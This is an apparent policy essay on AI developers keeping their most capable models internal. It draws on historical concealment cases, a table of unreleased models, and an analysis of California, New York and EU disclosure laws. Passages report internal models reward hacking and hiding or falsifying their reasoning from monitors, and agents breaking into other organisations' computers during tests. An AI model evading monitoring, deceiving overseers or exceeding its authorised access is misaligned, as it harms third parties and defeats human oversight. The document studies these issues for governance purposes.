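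Ferrell counted about 60 people outside the project who knew of or suspected the experiment before it became public. Some tried to stop it. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent at least half an hour telling He why the experiment was wrong, then assumed he had dissuaded him. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, said he had discouraged the idea and later urged him to get proper approval. When He told him of a pregnancy in April 2018, Quake replied with congratulations. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello objected to the experiment and asked not to hear more about it, but remained an adviser to He's company, according to his emails, reported in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019).

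*Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that some of these scientists later defended their silence by saying they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. Choi and Marchione describe a debate about how researchers should report troubling work, which suggests that many did not know whom to tell. The full extent of the scientists' involvement remains unclear. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) criticized American researchers and universities for giving incomplete or equivocal accounts.

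A secret can survive even when many people know it. Cohen mentions no one in the circle who alerted the authorities or the press. Many of them knew He Jiankui through the same company or university and could have assumed that someone else was dealing with the problem. Employees of an AI developer might likewise assume that a colleague or the safety team is handling a concern.

This case most strongly supports the claim about overconfidence. Other Chinese teams had edited embryos that could not develop into babies, and He Jiankui went further even though several experts told him he was wrong. Sharing judgements can correct the unilateralist's curse only if people give weight to the judgements they hear. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Another profile of the CRISPR-babies guy*, a *New Yorker* profile noted that he tended to hear only what he wanted from the experts he consulted.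 He also seems to have expected people who would have forbidden the experiment to accept it once they saw healthy babies, which gave him a reason to hide it until then.

Self-interest mattered too. The court found that the defendants had acted for "personal fame and gain", and He had discussed opening a clinic and raising money for a company that would offer genetic treatments to medical tourists. But ambition would have given him little reason to continue if he had foreseen disgrace and prison, so these motives make sense only if he was confident of a good reception.

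### What secrecy tells outsiders

Theranos, an American company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, kept its methods secret because they did not work as advertised. It said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and investors at one point valued it at about $9 billion. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the technology's failings in October 2015 with help from former employees. In a 2018 fraud case, the Securities and Exchange Commission said the company's own machine could perform only a small number of tests, and Theranos ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' equipment. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

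Holmes said in her defence that she had sincerely believed in the technology. If so, she too was overconfident, but about what the company could achieve rather than whether its work was safe. Theranos needed investors' money to continue, so commercial interest explains the concealment at least as well as overconfidence does.

Before 2015, outsiders who knew only that Theranos guarded its methods could not tell whether it was protecting a breakthrough or hiding a failure. A company with a real invention has good reason to refuse inspection, because competitors might learn how it works. Suppose outsiders think a secretive company is as likely to have a breakthrough as a failure, and that 90% of companies in either position would refuse an independent test. A refusal then leaves the odds even. The theory that people should treat silence as bad news assumes that disclosure does a company no harm,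 so it does not apply to a company that can plausibly cite trade secrets.

Volkswagen and Theranos both hid that they lacked what they claimed to have, which for Volkswagen was a clean engine that customers would want. Boeing hid how much its software could do, and He Jiankui hid a real, if reckless, technical achievement. An AI developer that refuses to let assessors examine its internal models could be hiding a system far stronger than its products or protecting an exaggerated reputation. Direct tests revealed what Volkswagen was hiding, and former employees helped reveal what Theranos was hiding.

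Because of the selection problem, the known cases also cannot show how often companies hide a danger out of overconfidence and how often they judge it accurately and accept it. Boeing's secret came out because aircraft crashed. Companies that hid a similar risk and had no accident may never have been found out. Some of their managers may have misjudged the danger just as badly, while others may have judged it correctly and hidden it anyway because the odds favoured them.

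## What AI companies have kept internal and how it became known

Most of what outsiders know about unreleased AI models comes from the companies that built them, whereas Volkswagen's and Boeing's secrets came out through road tests, crashes and court papers. AI companies choose what to announce, and they often don't say when staff began using a model. Leaks have revealed a little more.

### Models held inside companies

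The table lists some of the best-documented cases. The lag is the time from the earliest known date on which the company had the model to the first public account of what it could do. The company may release the model after that account or not at all.

| Model | Held internally from | First public account | Lag | Release | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | August 2022, when training ended | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | Same day | Company announcement |
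| OpenAI's o3 | Not public | 20 December 2024 | Unknown | 16 April 2025 | Company announcement |
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | Not public | 19 July 2025 | Unknown | Not for several months, the company said | Company announcement |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks | Selected partners only | A leak, then a company announcement |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 15 July 2026 or earlier | 14 August 2026 | At least 30 days | None planned | A report under the company's own policy |
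| Research version of Claude | Not public | November 2026 | Unknown | Unreleased on 24 November | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| OpenAI's model for mathematical proofs | Not public | 2026 | Unknown | Unreleased on 24 November | Its mathematical results |
| Stronger models at Anthropic and OpenAI, unnamed | Not public | 24 November 2026 | Unknown | Under debate | People who spoke to Axios |

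OpenAI's technical report, published with GPT-4, gave the date the model finished training. The six months that Stix and colleagues recorded covers only internal use, so it is slightly shorter than the time between the end of training and release. Some members of the public used GPT-4 before its release without knowing it, through the chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft said at first only that the chatbot ran on a new and more powerful OpenAI model, and confirmed that the model was GPT-4 on the day OpenAI released it.

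OpenAI published test scores for o3 almost four months before customers could use the model. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. A company hiding its progress would not have made either disclosure. But OpenAI did not say how long it had had these capabilities, so the announcements don't show how long it waited before disclosing them.

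Unreleased models also contributed to mathematics results in 2026. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years, with help from an unreleased "research" version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

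Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it, so a company can hardly overclaim by publishing one. But the proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed, what those attempts cost or how long the company had had the model. A model that excels at mathematics may also be only moderately useful for training its successor. The proofs therefore show that both companies had highly capable unreleased models, but they are weak evidence about secret acceleration.

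### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back mainly because it could break into computers. In tests, it found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic reasoned that defenders could use this ability to repair software, but that attackers would benefit too if anyone could buy access. Its safety policy did not require it to restrict the model. Mythos Preview was also the first model that Anthropic published a system card for without making it generally available.

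Outsiders learned of Mythos Preview earlier than Anthropic had intended, when Fortune reported in late March that the company had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model but did not publish evidence of its capabilities until the system card in April.

In the meantime, Anthropic's staff were already relying on the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the card, describes heavy internal use for coding, generating data and other work that the model did on its own. For six weeks, the strongest model covered by the company's latest published risk assessment was Claude Opus 4.6, which was significantly weaker.

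In the update, Anthropic also admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the model's development. It did not think the errors were dangerous at this model's level of ability, but it judged that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models. A company trying only to look good would probably have left this out. But Anthropic discovered some of these problems only after it had begun using the model, which is a reason not to rely on a developer's private judgement during the lag.

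### Anthropic's Model 2

Model 2 became publicly known through a rule Anthropic had set for itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly deployed models. It must also cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those already reported, either by automating research or by acting against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale research fully autonomously.

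If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of making that determination. Staff may already be using the model by then, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days after internal use begins. Anthropic can also describe other models voluntarily.

Anthropic published its 186-page August 2026 Risk Report on 14 August, the latest date its policy allowed. The report describes the company's models as they stood on 15 July. Mowshowitz comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

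The report mentions two unreleased models. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, and Model 2 is stronger. Only trusted partners could use Mythos 5, but according to Anthropic's system card, it and Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, are two configurations of one model. The public could therefore use a restricted form of Mythos 5 but not Model 2.

The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes the report as saying that Model 2 is better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others, but "overall slightly more capable". Anthropic also said that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz takes this as a hint that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes. That reads too much into the comparison, which sets only an upper limit on the size of the improvement.

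Mowshowitz also gives two sets of scores. One comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single number. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which he equates with about a month of progress. By comparison, *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, puts the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at about eight points, based on Anthropic's graph.

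The other set comes from CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding problems that Mythos Preview could diagnose reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, so Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that level.

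The two results are compatible. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it many general skills, in which case the broad index would underrate it. If he is right, the hidden lead was largest in the ability that matters most for automating AI research. Model 2's lead on CoBench was twelve and a half points over Mythos 5, but only eight over the older Mythos Preview, which had the best earlier score at 54.8%.

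Anthropic's employees used Model 2 "heavily". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) lists writing software, generating training data and automating other engineering among its tasks. Training data from an unreleased model can improve later products, so customers may benefit from Model 2 without using it. Kwon and Casper had this kind of influence in mind when they called internal deployment "upstream" of release.

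Anthropic had also become less sure of what its own models could do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the report's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once models solve nearly everything in a test, a better model cannot score much higher. Scores on CoBench could still rise, but the company had lost one of its clearest ways of telling whether its research models were approaching a dangerous level. Without such tests, even an honest developer could underreport its lead.

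Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "exploratory versions" of models that it does not intend to release, including Model 2. Mowshowitz suggests other possible reasons for keeping the model internal, including that it was too specialised to sell, that it was too dangerous, or that Anthropic feared it would speed up others. Heavy internal use is consistent with Anthropic's explanation, since an experiment can turn out to be useful, but it shows that a company can depend heavily on a model it calls "exploratory".

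Before opening Model 2 to all staff, Anthropic tried it in better-controlled settings and held a formal review. The review was much shorter than one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible, who had to rely largely on tests of earlier versions. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but argues that the main review should perhaps happen before a model is opened to all staff, because internal use may now be the greater danger. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of the Risk Report but did not.

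The report included other embarrassing facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights a failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz thought better of the company for revealing so much, assuming it had not silently left out the worst.

Outsiders can test that assumption only in limited ways. The policy lets Anthropic remove trade secrets and other confidential business information, but Anthropic promises to mark each deletion and to give the complete report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled people. For an earlier report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that the public version omitted. These checks might not reveal a model that the complete report also left out.

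### Employees who think the newest models are unsafe

By November, people inside the companies were describing a much wider gap. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than any they had released, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, although the models did not yet surpass people in virtually every field.

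Mills's sources worried about controlling the models. As models have become more capable, they have become better at cheating on the tests that earn them rewards in training. Researchers used to watch for this by reading the reasoning a model wrote before it answered. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

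OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins during training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic also said that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that stronger models existed.

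The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones. The number of sources and the mathematical results still make the central claim credible. "Far more powerful" in November is harder to compare with "slightly more capable" in August. The sources may have meant newer models than Model 2, or compared them with weaker products. METR has had access to internal models and can measure the gap more directly.

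One proposal is to keep the best models inside the companies permanently and let outsiders benefit through products for businesses, science and mathematics. Employees might support this for safety reasons. But if nobody outside could test the models, this arrangement would also make the deployment lag permanent, and rivals and officials would know only what the companies told them. In its reply, Anthropic explains why safety might not improve much either.

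### How fast the companies say they are moving

Even when a developer reveals its models, the public may not know how fast it is progressing. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that the public should know how the most capable systems are driving research inside AI companies, and that reports on particular risks and incidents are not enough. It published its figures on this the same weekend that its chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of faster progress. Kahn reports that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

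Other companies measured different things, which makes their statements hard to compare.

| Company and date | What it measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Work done by AI agents compared with human work | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finished unaided | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
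| Anthropic, August 2026 | Growth in its models' abilities compared with the rate before AI help | Some acceleration, but less than double |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Growth on an internal index of ability | A steady rate, with no significant speed-up |

OpenAI measured the work that goes into research, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked at the progress that results. Progress doesn't increase in proportion to work. If agents contribute 3.1 workdays for every human workday, the total work is 4.1 times what people do alone, but agents and people still share the same computing power, and some of the agents' work may be of little value. The figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind could therefore both be accurate even if the companies worked in similar ways.

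Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a warning threshold, and defines doubling as fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. If computing power and algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain each year, a doubled rate would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, which is far more than doubling what each researcher gets done. The threshold also requires that AI research automation could plausibly explain much of the change.

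Anthropic has had to decide whether an unusually large advance counts. Mythos Preview was above the previous trend, but the company attributed this to factors other than AI-accelerated research, with less confidence than for any earlier model. *Over eight months of progress in two* shows that the answer depends heavily on when the faster period is assumed to begin. If it starts with Opus 4.5, growth on the ECI rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, just below a doubling. If it starts with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

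A steep trend based on so few models could easily be a one-off. By the August report, the Opus models were on the old trend and the Mythos models were several months ahead of it. On 1 September, Anthropic concluded in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model's effect on research was in line with current trends, and METR's testing was consistent with that assessment. Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out well-specified tasks, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives as one reason AI help might still have limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* nevertheless argues that the company understates the danger.

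Google DeepMind has given two different impressions of how much AI is speeding up its work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the company had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

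Things may have changed between October and late November. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Mowshowitz considers this explanation for Anthropic's steady trend but finds it a stretch. The company may also have emphasised caution in a technical report and success in an interview. Nobody outside the company can choose among these explanations without the underlying figures, and the episode does not show that either statement was false.

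### Companies that publish little

By one measure, AI companies have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may reflect changes in the indicators and in the companies covered. The index also mainly covers models that companies already offer, so a developer could score well while disclosing nothing about a stronger unreleased model.

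The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, long known for publishing its research, had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic and had made it harder to get approval for publication. Six months is long enough to cover a whole generation of models. An embargo on an entire field also removes the kind of clue that Flerov noticed in 1942, because one missing paper no longer stands out.

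A developer can go further and offer no products at all. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The company announced that its first product would be a safe AI far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until then. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, which shows that a developer can raise money without showing a product, although few founders have Sutskever's reputation. The company was open about this plan, but without a public model for comparison, outsiders cannot estimate how far its internal work has advanced.

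### Innocent reasons and concealment

Testing for faults in a new kind of product is a good explanation for the shorter lags, which were six weeks for Mythos Preview and seven months for GPT-4. It explains Model 2 poorly, because staff used that model heavily and Anthropic had no plans to release it.

A company might keep a model internal because it is too expensive to run for millions of customers but worth running for a few thousand employees. Safety is a better-documented reason. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities. A company could keep a model off the market for either reason without hiding that the model exists.

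A safety measure can reduce what outsiders know even when the company doesn't intend to conceal anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that after some of the company's models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, it paused outside groups' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic did this to prevent further harm, and in the same document it called for a verifiable way to coordinate a slower pace of AI development. The pause still meant that fewer outsiders could examine those models.

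None of the cases in the table clearly meets the definition of concealment, because none includes evidence that a company kept a model secret from people to stop them from acting. Most entries come from information that a company volunteered. That is some evidence of good faith, especially where the news was unwelcome, but it also means that the table over-represents companies that disclose more. The table covers only two developers, both American, and includes no Chinese company or state project. Outsiders also usually can't tell what a company has told officials in private, so the government may have known all along about a model that was secret from the public.

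## What disclosure laws require and what they miss

Some governments now require AI companies to tell officials about models they keep secret from everyone else. California, New York and the European Union have laws that cover activity inside AI companies, and Illinois has passed one too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But lawmakers designed many of the duties for products, so those duties don't apply to a model that a company never releases.

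### California's Senate Bill 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The framework must cover internal use and explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally".

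The public gets a report on a model only when the developer makes the model available to outsiders, and giving it to an evaluator for testing doesn't count. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from public-records law. Amendments to the bill took internal-use assessments out of the public disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

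Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. From 2027 the office must publish anonymised information about incidents each year, but it does not have to do the same for the internal-use summaries.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe these reports. In the invented example of a developer that underrated its project's danger, hiding the advance seemed worth $1.4 billion more than disclosing it, so a $1 million fine would not change that choice even if the developer were certain to be caught. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good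 faith. An overconfident developer could therefore break this rule with a sincere but unreasonable statement.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Outsiders knew this model existed because it was released, but they might not know about one used only inside the company.

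The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which KQED says happened during an internal evaluation, exposed a larger gap in the law. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definitions help explain why. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if it materially raises catastrophic risk. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody can fall outside all four. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill, SB 1047.

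California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Attorney General's office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The courts have not yet decided the case.

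### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It uses the same size thresholds and definition of a critical incident as California's law. It also requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use, which go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

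Several terms are tougher than California's:

- A developer that wants to report less often than quarterly needs the office's agreement.
- It must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred.
- Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.
- The office can add reporting requirements through new rules.

Large developers must also register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office will publish a list of those registered. The registration form lists owners, addresses and contacts, so it will show which companies the law covers but not which models they have.

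New York can pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's law mentions sharing incident reports and employees' reports, but not these summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators to send such reports securely between states. That would inform more officials, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

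New York is still building the staff to enforce these requirements. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). On 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, and registration has opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

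### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, but they cover models that a company places "on the market". Kwon and Casper argue that the rules indirectly cover most internal models in serious use. Under the AI Act, a company can put an AI system into service for its "own use". Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, adds that when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as being on the market. Internal models usually come with tools and access to company computers, which makes them part of a system.

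This reading is plausible but untested. The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that its research model qualifies. Officials could reply that a model generating training data for the next product is essential to that product.

If the Act covers a model, its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass a set amount of computation. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, adds more detailed duties for companies that sign it. They give the Commission's AI Office a framework, which describes their safety processes in general terms, and a Model Report on each model they place on the market. The report includes test results and an account of how the company uses the model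 to develop or evaluate other models. Signatories must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, even if they never release the model. The public sees at most summaries of the information companies give the Commission.

Kwon and Casper's paper is somewhat inconsistent about what officials would receive. It treats most internal models as being on the market when it discusses the Act's scope, but later assumes that for a model used only internally, the AI Office would receive mainly the framework.

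Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

### One internal model under all three laws

Suppose a large developer has offices in California, New York and Ireland and has signed the EU's code. In 2027 it trains a model that it never releases.

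| What happens | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: training passes 10²⁶ operations | No notice of the model | Company must already have registered, but need not list the model | Notice to the Commission, if the Act covers the model |
| February: hundreds of staff start using it for research | Company follows its own review process; risk summary due within about three months | Same | Model Report if internal use counts as placing it on the market; otherwise only the general framework |
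| April: further training makes it much better at hacking | Next quarterly summary, if the company has assessed the change | Same | Updated Model Report, if one was due and the company judges the change material |
| June: it breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody | Probably no report | Probably no report | Report, if the incident counts as serious |

In either state, officials might first hear of the risk in a summary sent about three months after staff began using the model, and the summary would not have to say what the model can do. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks without announcing it, a period short enough to fit between two such summaries.

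The summaries are confidential, so they shorten the deployment lag for officials but not for rivals. The state laws therefore do little to support the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, unless officials use what they learn to enforce an agreement.

### Where the rules lose track of internal models

Kwon and Casper reviewed these laws in January 2026 and found three common gaps, all of which affect the imagined model.

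*Unclear scope.* Neither state explains when internal use becomes "extensive". It could depend on how many people use the model, how long they have used it or how much the company relies on it. A company can also go from trying a model to depending on it without making a formal decision. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does, such as whether it does work the company relies on, but officials would have to take the company's word for this. A threshold based on the total computation used to run the model would be easier to verify, although it might be a poor measure of danger.

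Compliance tests happen at fixed points, so they can miss changes made between them. A company has some reason to keep each version of a model it sells stable for customers, but it can change an internal model every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, although each change seemed minor. The EU's code ties reassessment to such changes rather than to dates, but the company decides whether a change is material. The quarterly summaries don't have to include the underlying test data.

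Neither state law gives officials an independent way to check a developer's summary, so they depend on what the developer says. Outsiders could test Volkswagen's cars, but an official reading about an internal model has nothing comparable to test. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. The proposed federal law on access to code and model weights would ban deployment without compliance, but the ban would apply only when a model leaves the developer's hands. A company that kept its model in-house could ignore its other duties under the law for years if nobody reported it.

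These are gaps in legal texts, and the paper does not show that any company has exploited them. New York has the power to make rules that could close some of them.

### What developers could be asked to disclose

The laws let companies decide what an internal-use summary contains. Charnock and colleagues propose specific questions under four headings and consider what could go wrong if developers answered them.

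| Subject | What the developer would disclose | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on tests of research skill, and their share of the computation used to run models internally | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | What the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Rivals learn its methods; officials or the public may object to weak supervision |
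| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models, how it has tried to defeat its own monitoring, and results of tests for misbehaviour | Attackers or a misbehaving model could learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and planned responses to worrying behaviour | Embarrassment; other companies could cite weak practices to excuse their own |

To reduce these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest dividing information between public and confidential reports, publishing averages, and delaying the release of some details. They would require a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days.

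Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that companies could answer with little effort: what worrying behaviour the company monitors for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of training changes an expert reviews. The answer about abilities could reveal a hidden lead. None of the four questions covers how much faster the company is working, so it could answer them all honestly and still conceal an acceleration. A large shift of computation towards internal models would be a better clue to acceleration, and Charnock and colleagues would have companies report it confidentially if publishing it might provoke rivals.

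They also warn that pressure to publish could make companies examine themselves less closely. SB 53 has a version of this problem, because a company that assesses less has less to summarise. The company must still follow its own published framework, however.

Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check, but they think it has little incentive to do so because its reports leave a written record. That seems optimistic, since Boeing also had a written record of its test pilot's slow response to MCAS, and regulators did not receive it in time to prevent the crashes.

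### Federal intervention and the reward for silence

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

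This approach makes releasing a model riskier, which gives companies a reason to keep their best models internal. The date of the government's early access is set by counting back 30 days from a planned release, so there is no such date for a model that a company never intends to release.

It is less clear that the approach rewards concealment. The June withdrawal gave developers reason to think intervention is more likely and more damaging than they had assumed, which makes hiding an advance more attractive. But a company that depends on selling models must eventually release them, and officials can intervene then whether or not the company disclosed the advance earlier. Concealment helps most when a model is worth more to the company in internal use than on sale, as it might be if it automated research.

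The government's own secrecy probably makes this worse. A developer that doesn't know what officials test for, or which results lead to restrictions, has to guess how likely they are to intervene, and one that already distrusts them will assume intervention is likely. If the government published its criteria, a developer confident that its model is safe would have more reason to submit it early.

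Companies kept disclosing after June. Anthropic described Model 2 in August, and OpenAI published its figures on automated research in September. These examples are evidence against a strong chilling effect, but nobody can count the disclosures companies decided not to make.

California's lawsuit creates a similar difficulty, since OpenAI itself had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Officials can't reasonably ignore a danger because a company admits it, but they could fine companies much more for hidden incidents than for reported ones. SB 53's $1 million limit on fines leaves little room for that.

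### What Anthropic told Congress

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, and 21 other members of Congress wrote to the company on 10 August, asking it to publish the logs and answer 17 questions within two weeks (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Individual members cannot compel a company to respond, as congressional committees can by issuing subpoenas.

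One question covered how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised environment, and how many of those events the company had disclosed. It also covered which internal systems could let a compromised model influence the training or testing of its successors.

Anthropic replied on the deadline. On 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs, had not fully answered most of the questions and had not addressed this one at all. He also said it had not explained what its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or whether it could now rule out further incidents. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

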